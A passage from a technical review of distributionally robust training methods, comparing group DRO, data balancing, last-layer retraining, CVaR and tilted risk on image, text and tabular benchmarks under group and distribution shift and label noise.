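Suppose a model predicts the same number θ for every case and the loss is squared error. Group A makes up 90% of the data and always has an outcome of 0, while outcomes in group B have mean 1 and variance 0.2. The risk is θ² for group A and (θ − 1)² + 0.2 for group B. Ordinary training gives θ = 0.1, with risks of 0.01 for A and 1.01 for B.

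If group DRO starts at θ = 0.1 with η = 0.1 and s = 0.1, the first step changes the weights from 0.5 each to 0.475 for A and 0.525 for B. The gradients are 0.2 and −1.8, so their weighted sum is −0.85, and θ rises to 0.185. Repeated updates with small enough steps bring θ to about 0.6, where both risks are 0.36. The average risk over the data rises from 0.11 to 0.36. The increase is large because no θ in this example suits both groups.

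Weighting the groups equally would give θ = 0.5, with risks of 0.25 and 0.45. Group DRO moves θ further, to 0.6, because group B is harder to predict. Fixed weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would give the same result, and Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights always exist when the loss is convex. But finding them requires solving the robust problem first, and they may not exist for a neural network. They also prove that their algorithm, which estimates the losses from a few cases at a time, converges in the convex case. The algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

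### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

The first results, from 2019, show how much regularisation matters. Strong regularisation here means penalising the squared parameters 1,000 to 10,000 times as heavily as usual. Early stopping means training for one pass through the images or three through the sentences. All figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Regularisation | Data | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
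|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| | CelebA | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| | CelebA | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| | CelebA | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

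With standard regularisation, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI, but it was 17 points better on Waterbirds. The researchers describe the two methods as performing similarly in this setting, but the Waterbirds result shows that real networks do not behave exactly as the theory predicts for endless training.

On Waterbirds and CelebA, regularisation alone lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training. A network that cannot fit everything does best on average by giving up the rare cases. Comparing the two methods under the same strong regularisation therefore flatters group DRO on these datasets, and it is fairer to let each use the settings that suit it. The researchers did this in a wider search, which also included training with equal group weights:

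| Data | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Equal weights, average | Equal weights, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 63.7 | 95.1 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 47.8 | 92.9 | 83.3 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 66.4 | 81.2 | 64.8 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 28, 41 and 11 points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common the small group will be when the model is used. Blond men are 0.9% of the CelebA training photographs. If the relative proportions of the other groups stay the same, group DRO has the higher overall accuracy once blond men make up more than about 5% of the photographs.

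The published standard deviations for worst-group accuracy, between 1 and 4 points, reflect only the number of test cases, not differences between training runs. For CelebA, they imply that the test set has only about 180 blond men. Performance becomes more even across groups but not across individual cases. For a right-or-wrong loss, the variance across cases is p(1 − p), where p is the average error rate. On Waterbirds, this variance rose from 0.029 to 0.061 because the average error rose.

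Models overfit small groups more, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g training cases. At C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. With the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.1 points.

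The method requires information about the misleading cue, but that information can be imperfect. In another CelebA test, the researchers defined the groups using whether the person wore lipstick instead of the person's sex, and added four irrelevant attributes, which gave 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

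### Balancing the groups

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked how much of this improvement needs a robust method. They compared group DRO with two simple ways of balancing the data: sampling every group equally often, and discarding cases until every group is as small as the smallest. For each method, they tried 50 combinations of settings and chose the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. They added CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments. The table gives worst-group accuracy with standard deviations over five runs. The paper does not report average accuracy.

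| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 |
| Equal sampling | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 |
| Discarding | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 |

Ordinary training improved most over the earlier results, by 22 points on Waterbirds and 32 on CelebA. Group DRO's lead over it shrank from 28 points to 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA, so much of the original gap came from the choice of settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, every method lost at least 10 points, and group DRO lost 15.

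Discarding cases works surprisingly well, even though it trains on only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images and about 3% of the CelebA photographs. It is the only method here that needs little regularisation. With weak regularisation, its worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average, compared with 10 for group DRO and 12 for equal sampling. The result of Zhai and colleagues helps to explain this, because removing training cases changes which solution fits them all, while reweighting them does not. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for a maximum-margin classifier, discarding can lower worst-group error when extreme cases are fairly common.

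MultiNLI is the exception. Group DRO beats the next-best method there by 8 points, far more than the variation between runs. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, so relying on this cue causes errors in relatively few cases. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing then does more harm than good, because it removes most of the data or, when training stops early, has a similar effect.

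Group DRO's results varied least between runs on three of the four datasets and most on Waterbirds. The runs differed in the order of the cases, the discarded cases and the starting values of the last layer, but all used the same training data, so they do not measure variability across training samples.

### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network's last layer combines the features that the earlier layers have extracted. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that ordinary training learns the right features and fails only by giving the misleading ones too much weight in this layer. They trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, and its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when the test images showed the birds against a plain grey background. For a network whose training data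 contained no birds on the wrong background, it rose from 38.4% to 94%.

The method first trains a network normally and discards the last layer. It then fits a logistic regression to the network's features, using held-out data with equal numbers of cases from each group and an L1 penalty to drop irrelevant features. It repeats the regression on ten random balanced subsets and averages the coefficients. The results below are means and standard deviations over five runs.

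| Data | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | New last layer, average | New last layer, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1 ± 0.1 | 74.9 ± 2.4 | 94.2 ± 0.4 | 92.9 ± 0.2 |
| CelebA | 95.3 ± 0.0 | 46.9 ± 2.8 | 91.3 ± 0.3 | 88.3 ± 1.1 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 ± 0.1 | 65.9 ± 0.3 | 82.1 ± 0.2 | 74.7 ± 0.7 |
| CivilComments | 92.1 ± 0.1 | 55.6 ± 0.6 | 87.2 ± 0.3 | 70.1 ± 0.8 |

On every dataset except MultiNLI, this approach came close to or beat the published group DRO results while using group labels for only the small held-out set. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points. Worst-group accuracy varied much less between runs on the two image datasets and slightly more on the two text datasets.

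The ordinary networks here did much worse than those of Idrissi and colleagues, so part of the improvement again comes from the weaker baseline. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data and found that it could improve results for the worst group, but the retrained models were still susceptible to misleading cues.

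### Twelve datasets and four kinds of shift

Waterbirds and CelebA have unusually strong misleading cues. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. In the main comparison, the methods had no group labels for the training or validation data, so group DRO used the classes as its groups. This is harder than the setting group DRO was designed for, but it is common in practice.

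Averaged over the datasets, worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ordinary training, 64.5% for group DRO, 64.3% for sampling classes equally and 66.2% for last-layer retraining. A version of DRO that identifies hard cases automatically reached only 57.8%. Group DRO did better than ordinary training on seven datasets and worse on five, and 60% of its total gain came from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7%.

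Each result is an average of three runs with different random seeds. Group DRO had the smaller standard deviation on nine of the 12 datasets, with the largest drops on Waterbirds (from 4.7 to 0.4 points) and the image collection NICO++ (from 4.1 to 0.9). If the two methods were equally variable, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so this is weak evidence that group DRO varies less between runs.

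The benefit of balancing the last layer depends on what is wrong with the data. It raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points where the main problem was a misleading cue and by 11.9 points where it was a rare class. It made no difference where some kinds of case were rare but their labels were balanced, and it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points where the test data contained kinds of case that the training data lacked. The last result is unsurprising because reweighting known groups cannot represent a new one.

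Yang and colleagues also found that settings can sometimes be chosen without group labels. On six datasets, stopping training when accuracy on the worst class peaked gave a worst-group accuracy that was, on average, within 1.8 points of the accuracy at the best possible stopping point. Stopping when overall accuracy peaked left worst-group accuracy 15 points below that best value.

Finally, they warn that on some datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision, meaning precision for the class where it is lowest. For example, a classifier that reports disease more readily misses fewer sick patients in the worst group, but more of its alarms are false. A hospital that looks only at worst-group accuracy would not notice the extra false alarms.

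### The same tests in 2026

Researchers still use much the same tests. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) evaluates its method on Waterbirds and CelebA with ResNet-50, alongside skin images and two sets of digits, and uses group DRO as its comparison for methods that know the groups. *SAGE* (2026) gives these percentages for earlier methods, with standard deviations where available:

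| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 92.0 ± 0.6 | 89.9 ± 0.6 | 93.9 ± 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 93.3 ± 0.5 | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 91.3 ± 0.3 | 88.3 ± 1.1 |
| DISC, no group labels | 93.8 ± 0.7 | 88.7 ± 0.4 | – | – |

On Waterbirds, a method without group labels now comes within about a point of group DRO's worst-group accuracy and has higher average accuracy. But group labels can still matter greatly for choosing a method's settings. Just Train Twice, which trains a second model with extra weight on the first one's mistakes, has a worst-group accuracy on CelebA of 81.1% with group labels in the validation data and 40.6% without them.

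Other recent work adapts group DRO to new conditions. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) combines it with training that protects the privacy of individual records. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for data whose labels are correlated with their source, describes a variant that also reweights cases within each group, for use when the named groups do not fully capture the misleading cues. Group DRO still needs regularisation. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) again warns that low training loss on a minority group does not guarantee accuracy on new cases from it.

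ResNet-50 is about ten years old, so these figures may not carry over to larger models trained on more data. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently with pretraining on larger and more diverse image collections. Better pretraining can therefore help small groups without any change to the loss.

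## Tabular data from other places and years

Most predictions in hospitals, banks and public offices come from tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column a measurement. A bank may train a model on loans from one state and use it in another, or train on past years and use it next year. In two large comparisons from 2023, robust training did not consistently beat well-tuned ordinary models, although it should help when a model meets a distribution other than the one that produced its sample. One likely reason is that the usual ambiguity sets suit changes in who appears in the data better than changes in how outcomes depend on the inputs.

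### Input shift and relationship shift

Under input shift, which statisticians also call covariate shift, some kinds of case become more or less common, but cases with the same inputs keep the same chance of each outcome. Under relationship shift, or concept shift, those chances change. Real changes usually involve both.

Suppose a model predicts whether a worker earns over $50,000 using only whether she has a degree. The next table compares two rules, one that predicts "yes" for graduates only and one that predicts "no" for everyone. Distance is the chi-square divergence from the training distribution.

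| Place | Share with a degree | Graduates over $50,000 | Others over $50,000 | Distance | Error, "yes" for graduates | Error, "no" for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40% | 70% | 20% | 0 | 24% | 40% |
| Input shift | 60% | 70% | 20% | 0.083 | 26% | 50% |
| Relationship shift | 40% | 30% | 20% | 0.152 | 40% | 24% |

A chi-square ball with ε = 0.1 includes the input shift but not the relationship shift. Enlarging the ball would not help because, as the previous section explained, the worst-case error over such a ball ranks classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error rates. Robust training would still choose the first rule, which is the wrong one after the relationship shift.

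When the data has many inputs, reweighting may not be able to represent a relationship shift at all. If only one worker in the sample has a particular combination of age, occupation and weekly hours, the sample contains only one outcome for that combination, and reweighting cannot change it.

### Seven shifts in census and traffic data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built a benchmark called WhyShift to find out which kind of shift lowers performance in practice, a change in the inputs or a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. It uses five datasets from the American census and traffic records. To separate the two causes, the researchers reweighted the data from the training place and the new place to a common mix of inputs. Any remaining difference in performance must come from the relationship, and they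 attributed the rest of the drop to the inputs.

The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The last column is the R² of a straight line that predicts accuracy in the new place from accuracy in the old one, fitted across 22 methods with 200 settings each.

| Prediction | Change | Drop | Share due to relationship | R² |
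|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
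| Income over $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers constructed the last shift by changing the proportions of younger and older people, because they found so few natural input shifts. In most of the 169 pairs of places or years where accuracy dropped by more than eight points, the larger part of the drop came from a change in the relationship between inputs and outcome. The paper gives this share as 80% in one passage and 87% in another. Where the relationship changed most, accuracy in the training place did not reliably predict accuracy in the new one.

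Older tests would not have revealed this. Liu and colleagues measure the percentage by which a transferred model's error exceeds that of the best model for the new population. In the example above, this relative regret is 40/24 − 1, or 67%. The regret was small for models trained on the largest demographic group in several popular datasets and used on the smallest, so good results on those datasets are weak evidence of how a model will handle relationship shifts.

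The only natural change over time in the table was mainly an input shift, but one state and two years are not much to generalise from. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) takes up the argument that all tabular data are in some sense temporal, so researchers should train on earlier cases and test on later ones.

### Robust networks against tuned trees

The 22 methods in WhyShift included five robust ones: two that reweight cases within a ball around the training distribution, a version of each that resists outliers, and group DRO. For each method, Liu and colleagues tried 200 settings and chose the one that did best on validation data from the same place as the training data.

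Tree ensembles such as XGBoost did well on the new data in six of the seven settings. The robust methods were competitive in three: Mississippi to Hawaii, New York to Bogotá, and younger to older Californians. The first two are almost pure relationship shifts and the third is a pure input shift, so the type of shift does not predict where robust training did well. The trees lost about as much accuracy as other methods did, so they probably did better on the new data because they were more accurate to begin with.

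This comparison mixes the effect of robust training with the effect of model type, because the reweighting methods were used to train neural networks, which often do worse than trees on tabular data. A robustly trained network can do worse than an ordinary tree ensemble and still do better than the same network with ordinary training.

The second benchmark allows that comparison. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) collects 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health care, finance, education and public policy. It compares 19 methods, each tuned with 100 trials on familiar validation data. The table gives accuracy on familiar test data and then on shifted test data for six tasks. CatBoost is a tree ensemble, and the last two columns use the same kind of network.

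| Task | What changes | CatBoost | Ordinary network | DRO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil's next answer is correct | School | 94.3 → 58.4% | 93.3 → 58.3% | 93.2 → 58.3% |
| Home-equity loan repaid | Credit risk level | 72.7 → 58.2% | 73.4 → 53.8% | 74.5 → 43.1% |
| Low college completion rate | Type of institution | 95.7 → 88.5% | 94.7 → 84.5% | 95.0 → 86.2% |
| Diabetes | Race | 87.7 → 83.3% | 87.7 → 83.2% | 87.6 → 83.2% |
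| Household receives food stamps | Region | 84.9 → 82.5% | 84.1 → 81.5% | 84.4 → 81.9% |
| High lead level in a child's blood | Poverty level | 97.1 → 92.0% | 97.1 → 92.0% | 97.1 → 92.0% |

On shifted data, robust training raised the network's accuracy by 1.7 points for colleges and 0.4 for food stamps, made no difference on three tasks, and lowered it by almost 11 points for loans. CatBoost was at least as accurate as the robust network on all six tasks. The 95% intervals for the two networks overlap for colleges. These intervals reflect only the number of test cases, not how much the results would vary across training samples.

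The robust network's loan result can be explained by the network giving every borrower the same answer. The proportion of borrowers who repay changes by about 31 points between the familiar and shifted groups, and the network's accuracy falls by the same amount. The results on the lead task fit the same pattern for all three methods, so they provide no evidence about robustness.

Across all the methods, Gardner and colleagues found that robust training narrowed the gap between accuracy on familiar and shifted data mainly by lowering accuracy on familiar data. On the food stamp task, for example, a version of group DRO that used the two outcomes as its groups scored 77.1% on familiar data and 75.2% on shifted data. This gap of 1.9 points was smaller than CatBoost's 2.4, but the group DRO model was 7.3 points less accurate than CatBoost in the new region.

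If anything, the choice of tasks favoured the alternatives to trees. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks on which tuned tree ensembles lost accuracy, and where there was no obvious way to divide the data, they held out the part on which trees lost the most. Even so, no method consistently beat the trees. This selection also means that the accuracy gaps, which range from 1 to 34 points for the best tree model, overstate the effect of a typical change of place.

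Gardner and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.81 between familiar and shifted accuracy, pooled across all tasks. Pooling can raise the correlation because some tasks are easier than others on both familiar and shifted data, so this result need not contradict WhyShift, which compares models within one task. Someone choosing among models needs the within-task comparison.

### Which data to tune on

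The loan task also shows how much a ranking can depend on the validation data. On familiar borrowers, giving everyone the same answer was the most accurate method in the table, at 74.5%, ahead of CatBoost's 72.7%. On shifted borrowers, CatBoost led by 15 points. The familiar test set has fewer than 300 borrowers, so the 1.8-point difference could easily be chance, but a tuning procedure would still use it to choose between methods.

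Liu and colleagues tested this for the move from California to Puerto Rico. They chose settings on Californian data by three rules, which gave similar results: the highest average accuracy, the smallest difference between subgroups, and the highest accuracy in the worst subgroup. Choosing settings on validation data from Puerto Rico substantially improved the robust methods and the tree ensembles, but methods that rebalance the training data gained little.

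Robust methods can gain a lot from such data because their accuracy in the new place varies widely between settings. (This is variation between settings of one method, which is separate from spread across cases and variability across training samples.) The improvement suggests that some settings suit the new place, but that data from the old place is not enough to identify them.

However, someone who has labelled cases from Puerto Rico can also train on them, so a fair comparison should give ordinary training the same cases. A small validation set is also noisy. With 250 cases, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 2.7 points, so the choice of the best among 200 settings would depend partly on luck.

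### Adding data or a missing column

Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled cases from Puerto Rico to the training data for five ordinary methods. To choose which cases to collect, they fitted one model to each place, again with a common mix of inputs, and used a small decision tree to find where the models' predictions differed most. For XGBoost, the largest differences were mainly among college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Drawing the 250 cases from this group raised accuracy more than drawing them at random from the whole population.

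The finding also suggested that accuracy fell because the dataset did not record how well people spoke English. Jobs of this kind depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. When the researchers added English proficiency from the census, XGBoost's drop in accuracy shrank from about ten points to about two.

For instance, suppose that in both places of the earlier example, 80% of graduates with fluent English earn over $50,000, compared with 20% of other graduates. If five-sixths of the graduates are fluent in the training place and one-sixth in the new one, the overall figures are 70% and 30%, as in the table. If fluency is added as an input, the relationship between inputs and income is the same in both places, and only the distribution of inputs differs. Answering "yes" for fluent graduates and "no" for the others then gives an error of 20% in both places, which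 is lower than the error of either original rule in either place.

No ambiguity set could have produced that improvement from the original columns alone. But the new column helps only with the problem it was meant to fix, and it made no significant difference when the researchers applied Californian models to South Dakota.

### Later comparisons and software

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the WhyShift comparison. Its August 2025 revision covers eight datasets, 172 pairs of distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 combinations of method and settings. Robust methods again did no better than ordinary ones. Performance depended more on the type of model, such as trees or a network, and the tuning of its other settings than on the choice of ambiguity set or its radius.

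Software now makes it easier to separate these factors. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python library of 79 methods that combine 14 robust formulations with nine kinds of model. Some are approximate robust versions of tree ensembles, so researchers can compare ordinary trees with robust trees rather than with robust networks. The library's own tests measure running time. With 10,000 cases, one formulation took over two hours in a basic implementation and 2.7 seconds in the library. *skwdro* (Florian, Azizian and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar tool for Wasserstein sets only.

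The library also has separate sets of distributions for the two kinds of shift. One lets only the mix of inputs change, and the other lets only the outcomes for given inputs change. In the income example, the second set would hold the share of graduates at 40% but allow their chance of a high income to fall. Users can load the WhyShift and TableShift data to test whether these sets do better than general ones.

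### Sets designed for an expected shift

Defenders of DRO can reply that these benchmarks mostly tested generic balls, which guard against every change in the data distribution up to a given size. Fang and colleagues argue that such balls may protect against changes that hardly affect the losses the decision maker cares about.

The income example illustrates how much a better set could help. Suppose the model now predicts a probability for each group, with squared error as the loss, and the modeller thinks graduates may earn less in the new place. She could use a chi-square ball just large enough to include the relationship shift, or a set containing only the two distributions she has in mind.

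| Training | Prediction for graduates | Prediction for others | Risk in the training place | Risk in the new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.180 | 0.244 |
| Chi-square ball | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.234 | 0.242 |
| Set of two distributions | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.196 | 0.196 |

The ball also includes distributions in which people without degrees have higher incomes, so training against it moves both predictions towards one half and makes the model almost useless in either place. Training against the smaller set changes only the prediction for graduates, which raises the risk by 0.016 in the training place and lowers it by 0.048 in the new one. But the improvement depends on guessing the direction of the shift correctly. If 90% of graduates in the new place earned over $50,000, ordinary training would have a risk of 0.148 there, while the model trained on the two distributions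 would still have a risk of 0.196.

Researchers have begun to learn such structure from data. Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start from a generative model that produces possible outcomes for the situation at hand, such as next week's demand or the paths of nearby pedestrians. A Wasserstein ball around those outcomes could include paths that no pedestrian would take. Zhang and colleagues instead require every distribution in the set to come from a chosen family of generators. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

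1. Adjust a second generator so that its outcomes are as costly as possible for the current decision. A penalty keeps them close to those of the original generator, as measured by a smoothed relative of the Wasserstein distance that needs only samples.
2. Adjust the decision to do better on the second generator's outcomes.

Compared with decisions that rely on the original generator, this reduced regret in an inventory problem by 60% in rare situations and halved collisions in a navigation task. The baseline was not robust at all, so these figures show that robustness helped, but not that the generated set was better than a generic ball. The first step can also miss the true worst case, because the search may stop at a local one. If the family of generators cannot represent the new conditions, the set will not include them.

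In *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026) compare a more informative ambiguity set with simpler ones. They build one set for each data source, matched to that source's flaws, and keep only the distributions that belong to all of them. Suppose a small hospital's few records are consistent with a complication rate between 10% and 40%. A large medical centre has a rate of 12%, and doctors believe the two hospitals' rates differ by at most eight points, which puts the small hospital's rate between 4% and 20%. Only rates between 10% and 20% fit both sources, so the worst case falls from 40% to 20%. A single set that enclosed both ranges would still extend to 40%.

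The difficulty is computational, because known exact methods for Wasserstein balls have to consider every combination of one case from each source. Three sources of 1,000 cases produce a billion combinations. Şen and colleagues use an approximation whose size grows only with the total number of cases. When they trained a classifier from noisy averages and histograms, it came roughly twice as close to the best achievable performance as classifiers trained with a single set. The experiment tested training from incomplete summaries of the data, not moving a model to another state or year, where the modeller would also have to judge how much the data differ between the two.

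## Outliers and wrong labels

Training that gives extra weight to high losses also gives extra weight to mistakes in the data. If a clerk records the wrong diagnosis for a patient, a model that predicts the true diagnosis has a high loss for that patient. Robust training then pulls the model towards the mistake. Because the number of mistakes differs from sample to sample, this can raise the variability that robust training is supposed to lower. Filters can limit the damage, but the loss alone is not enough to distinguish rare cases from wrong labels.

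### When only the worst tenth counts

The effect is easiest to calculate for conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst share of losses, which also goes by the name of expected shortfall. Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, use a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev, which for the worst 10% of losses is

minimum over c of [c + 10 × mean of max(0, ℓᵢ − c)].

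The best c is the loss that separates the worst tenth of cases from the rest. CVaR is also the worst-case average loss over an ambiguity set, which contains every reweighting that gives no case more than ten times its usual weight.

Suppose 5 of 100 training cases have wrong labels. A fairly good model gives the recorded label a probability of 5% in those cases and 90% in the others, so the log losses are 3.0 and 0.1. Ordinary training gives the wrong labels 5% of the weight, but training on only the ten worst losses gives them 50%, because all five are among those ten. A better model would have the same problem, since it would give the wrong labels even lower probabilities.

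A second example shows how this affects variability across training samples. Every patient stays in hospital for 4 days, but typing errors turn 5% of the records into 40 days. The model predicts one number for everyone, and the loss is the absolute error. With 100 training cases, ordinary training almost always predicts 4 days. Training on the worst 10% predicts 4 days if the sample has fewer than five errors and 22 days if it has more than five. With exactly five, every prediction from 4 to 22 days scores equally well. About 44% of samples lead to a prediction of 4 days, which has zero risk for real patients, and about 38% lead to a prediction of 22 days, which has a risk of 18 days.

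### Unstable training on court records

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found a related kind of instability in practice. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 records from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. They compared ordinary training with CVaR and a chi-square ball. Both robust methods had lower test accuracy than ordinary training, and their accuracy jumped up and down from one pass through the data to the next. Their losses fell steadily all the while, so the optimisation itself was working. (This is variation within a single training run, which is separate from both spread across cases and variability across training samples.)

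To test whether outliers were responsible, the researchers trained an ordinary model and removed the 200 records with the highest losses, repeating this for a total of five rounds. On the remaining 4,049 records, the robust methods became accurate and stable. When the researchers then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got only slightly worse, but the robust methods became inaccurate and unstable again.

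The second half of this experiment is more convincing. Ordinary training is only about 69% accurate on these data, so many of the 1,000 records with the highest losses probably belong to people who simply did not behave as the model predicted. Removing them makes the task easier whether or not the records are wrong. *Contextures* (2025), a later account of the same experiment, also raises the objection that high-loss cases need not be outliers.

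### Discarding the highest losses first

The remedy that Zhai and colleagues propose adds a filter to each training step:

1. Calculate the loss on each case in a small batch of training data.
2. Discard a fixed share of the batch, starting with the highest losses.
3. Apply CVaR or the chi-square ball to the remaining cases, and adjust the model.

A discarded case can return if the model later fits it better. In the example with 100 cases, discarding the top 5% removes all five wrong labels. Discarding only 2% leaves three of them, and those three carry 31% of the weight in the worst tenth of the remaining cases. Discarding 10% also removes five valid cases.

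Zhai and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments without using group labels in training. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals over five or ten runs.

| Training | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 64.6 ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 63.9 ± 4.4 |
| CVaR with discarding | 69.1 ± 0.1 | 72.2 ± 3.1 | 68.0 ± 2.1 |
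| Chi-square | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 67.8 ± 3.2 | 65.6 ± 1.5 |
| Chi-square with discarding | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 68.3 ± 1.8 | 67.2 ± 2.5 |

Discarding raised all six worst-group figures, although the gain for the chi-square ball on CelebA was far smaller than the uncertainty. In that case, discarding also lowered average accuracy from 83.9% to 82.2%. Ordinary training reached 95.0%.

The next table shows how much test accuracy on CelebA varied during training, as a standard deviation in percentage points.

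| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| CVaR | 11.5 | 21.5 |
| CVaR with discarding | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| Chi-square | 8.9 | 19.1 |
| Chi-square with discarding | 1.6 | 13.0 |

The filter made robust training much steadier, but ordinary training was steadier still.

Choosing how much data to discard is difficult. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA peaked when 0.5% was discarded, and the researchers guess that this is close to the true share of bad data. The smallest group contains about 0.8% of the photographs, so the stability test, which discarded 1%, could have removed that entire group if its members had the highest losses. The researchers also needed group labels in the validation data to choose the final models, and none of the alternatives they tried was satisfactory.

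### One parameter for both purposes

*Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) uses the relative-entropy score, (1/t) log(mean of exp(tℓᵢ)), with a tilt t in place of δ, and allows t to be negative as well as positive. A positive tilt gives hard cases more weight, and a negative tilt gives them less. In the example of 100 cases above, the five wrong labels get 94% of the weight at t = 2 and 0.02% at t = −2. A negative tilt is the reverse of DRO because it takes the best case over reweightings, with a penalty for departing from the sample. The objective also loses convexity, so training can get stuck at a poor solution.

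Li and colleagues tested a negative tilt by predicting the biological activity of chemical compounds after replacing 40% of the training outcomes with random numbers. With t = −2, the root mean squared error on clean test data fell from 2.83 to 1.10, compared with 1.07 for training on the uncorrupted cases alone. The noise in this test had no pattern, but the researchers found that when most of the data are bad and follow their own pattern, a negative tilt can fit the bad data instead.

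To test a positive tilt, they compressed credit records into a few dimensions and compared how much information this lost for customers with more and less education. The losses for the two groups were almost equal at t = 200, and the gap narrowed less at t = 10.

Li and colleagues also combined the two signs, applying a positive tilt between classes and a negative tilt within each class. They used the HIV-1 protein data with one rare sequence for every 20 common ones. In a second version, they randomly reshuffled 30% of the labels. The table gives the percentage of test sequences that each method classified correctly.

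| Training | Rare class, clean labels | Rare class, noisy labels | Overall, clean labels | Overall, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.3 | 24.0 | 88.8 | 83.1 |
| Duchi and Namkoong's chi-square method | 62.2 | 5.1 | 90.6 | 79.2 |
| Tilt at both levels | 83.6 | 77.8 | 92.1 | 90.0 |

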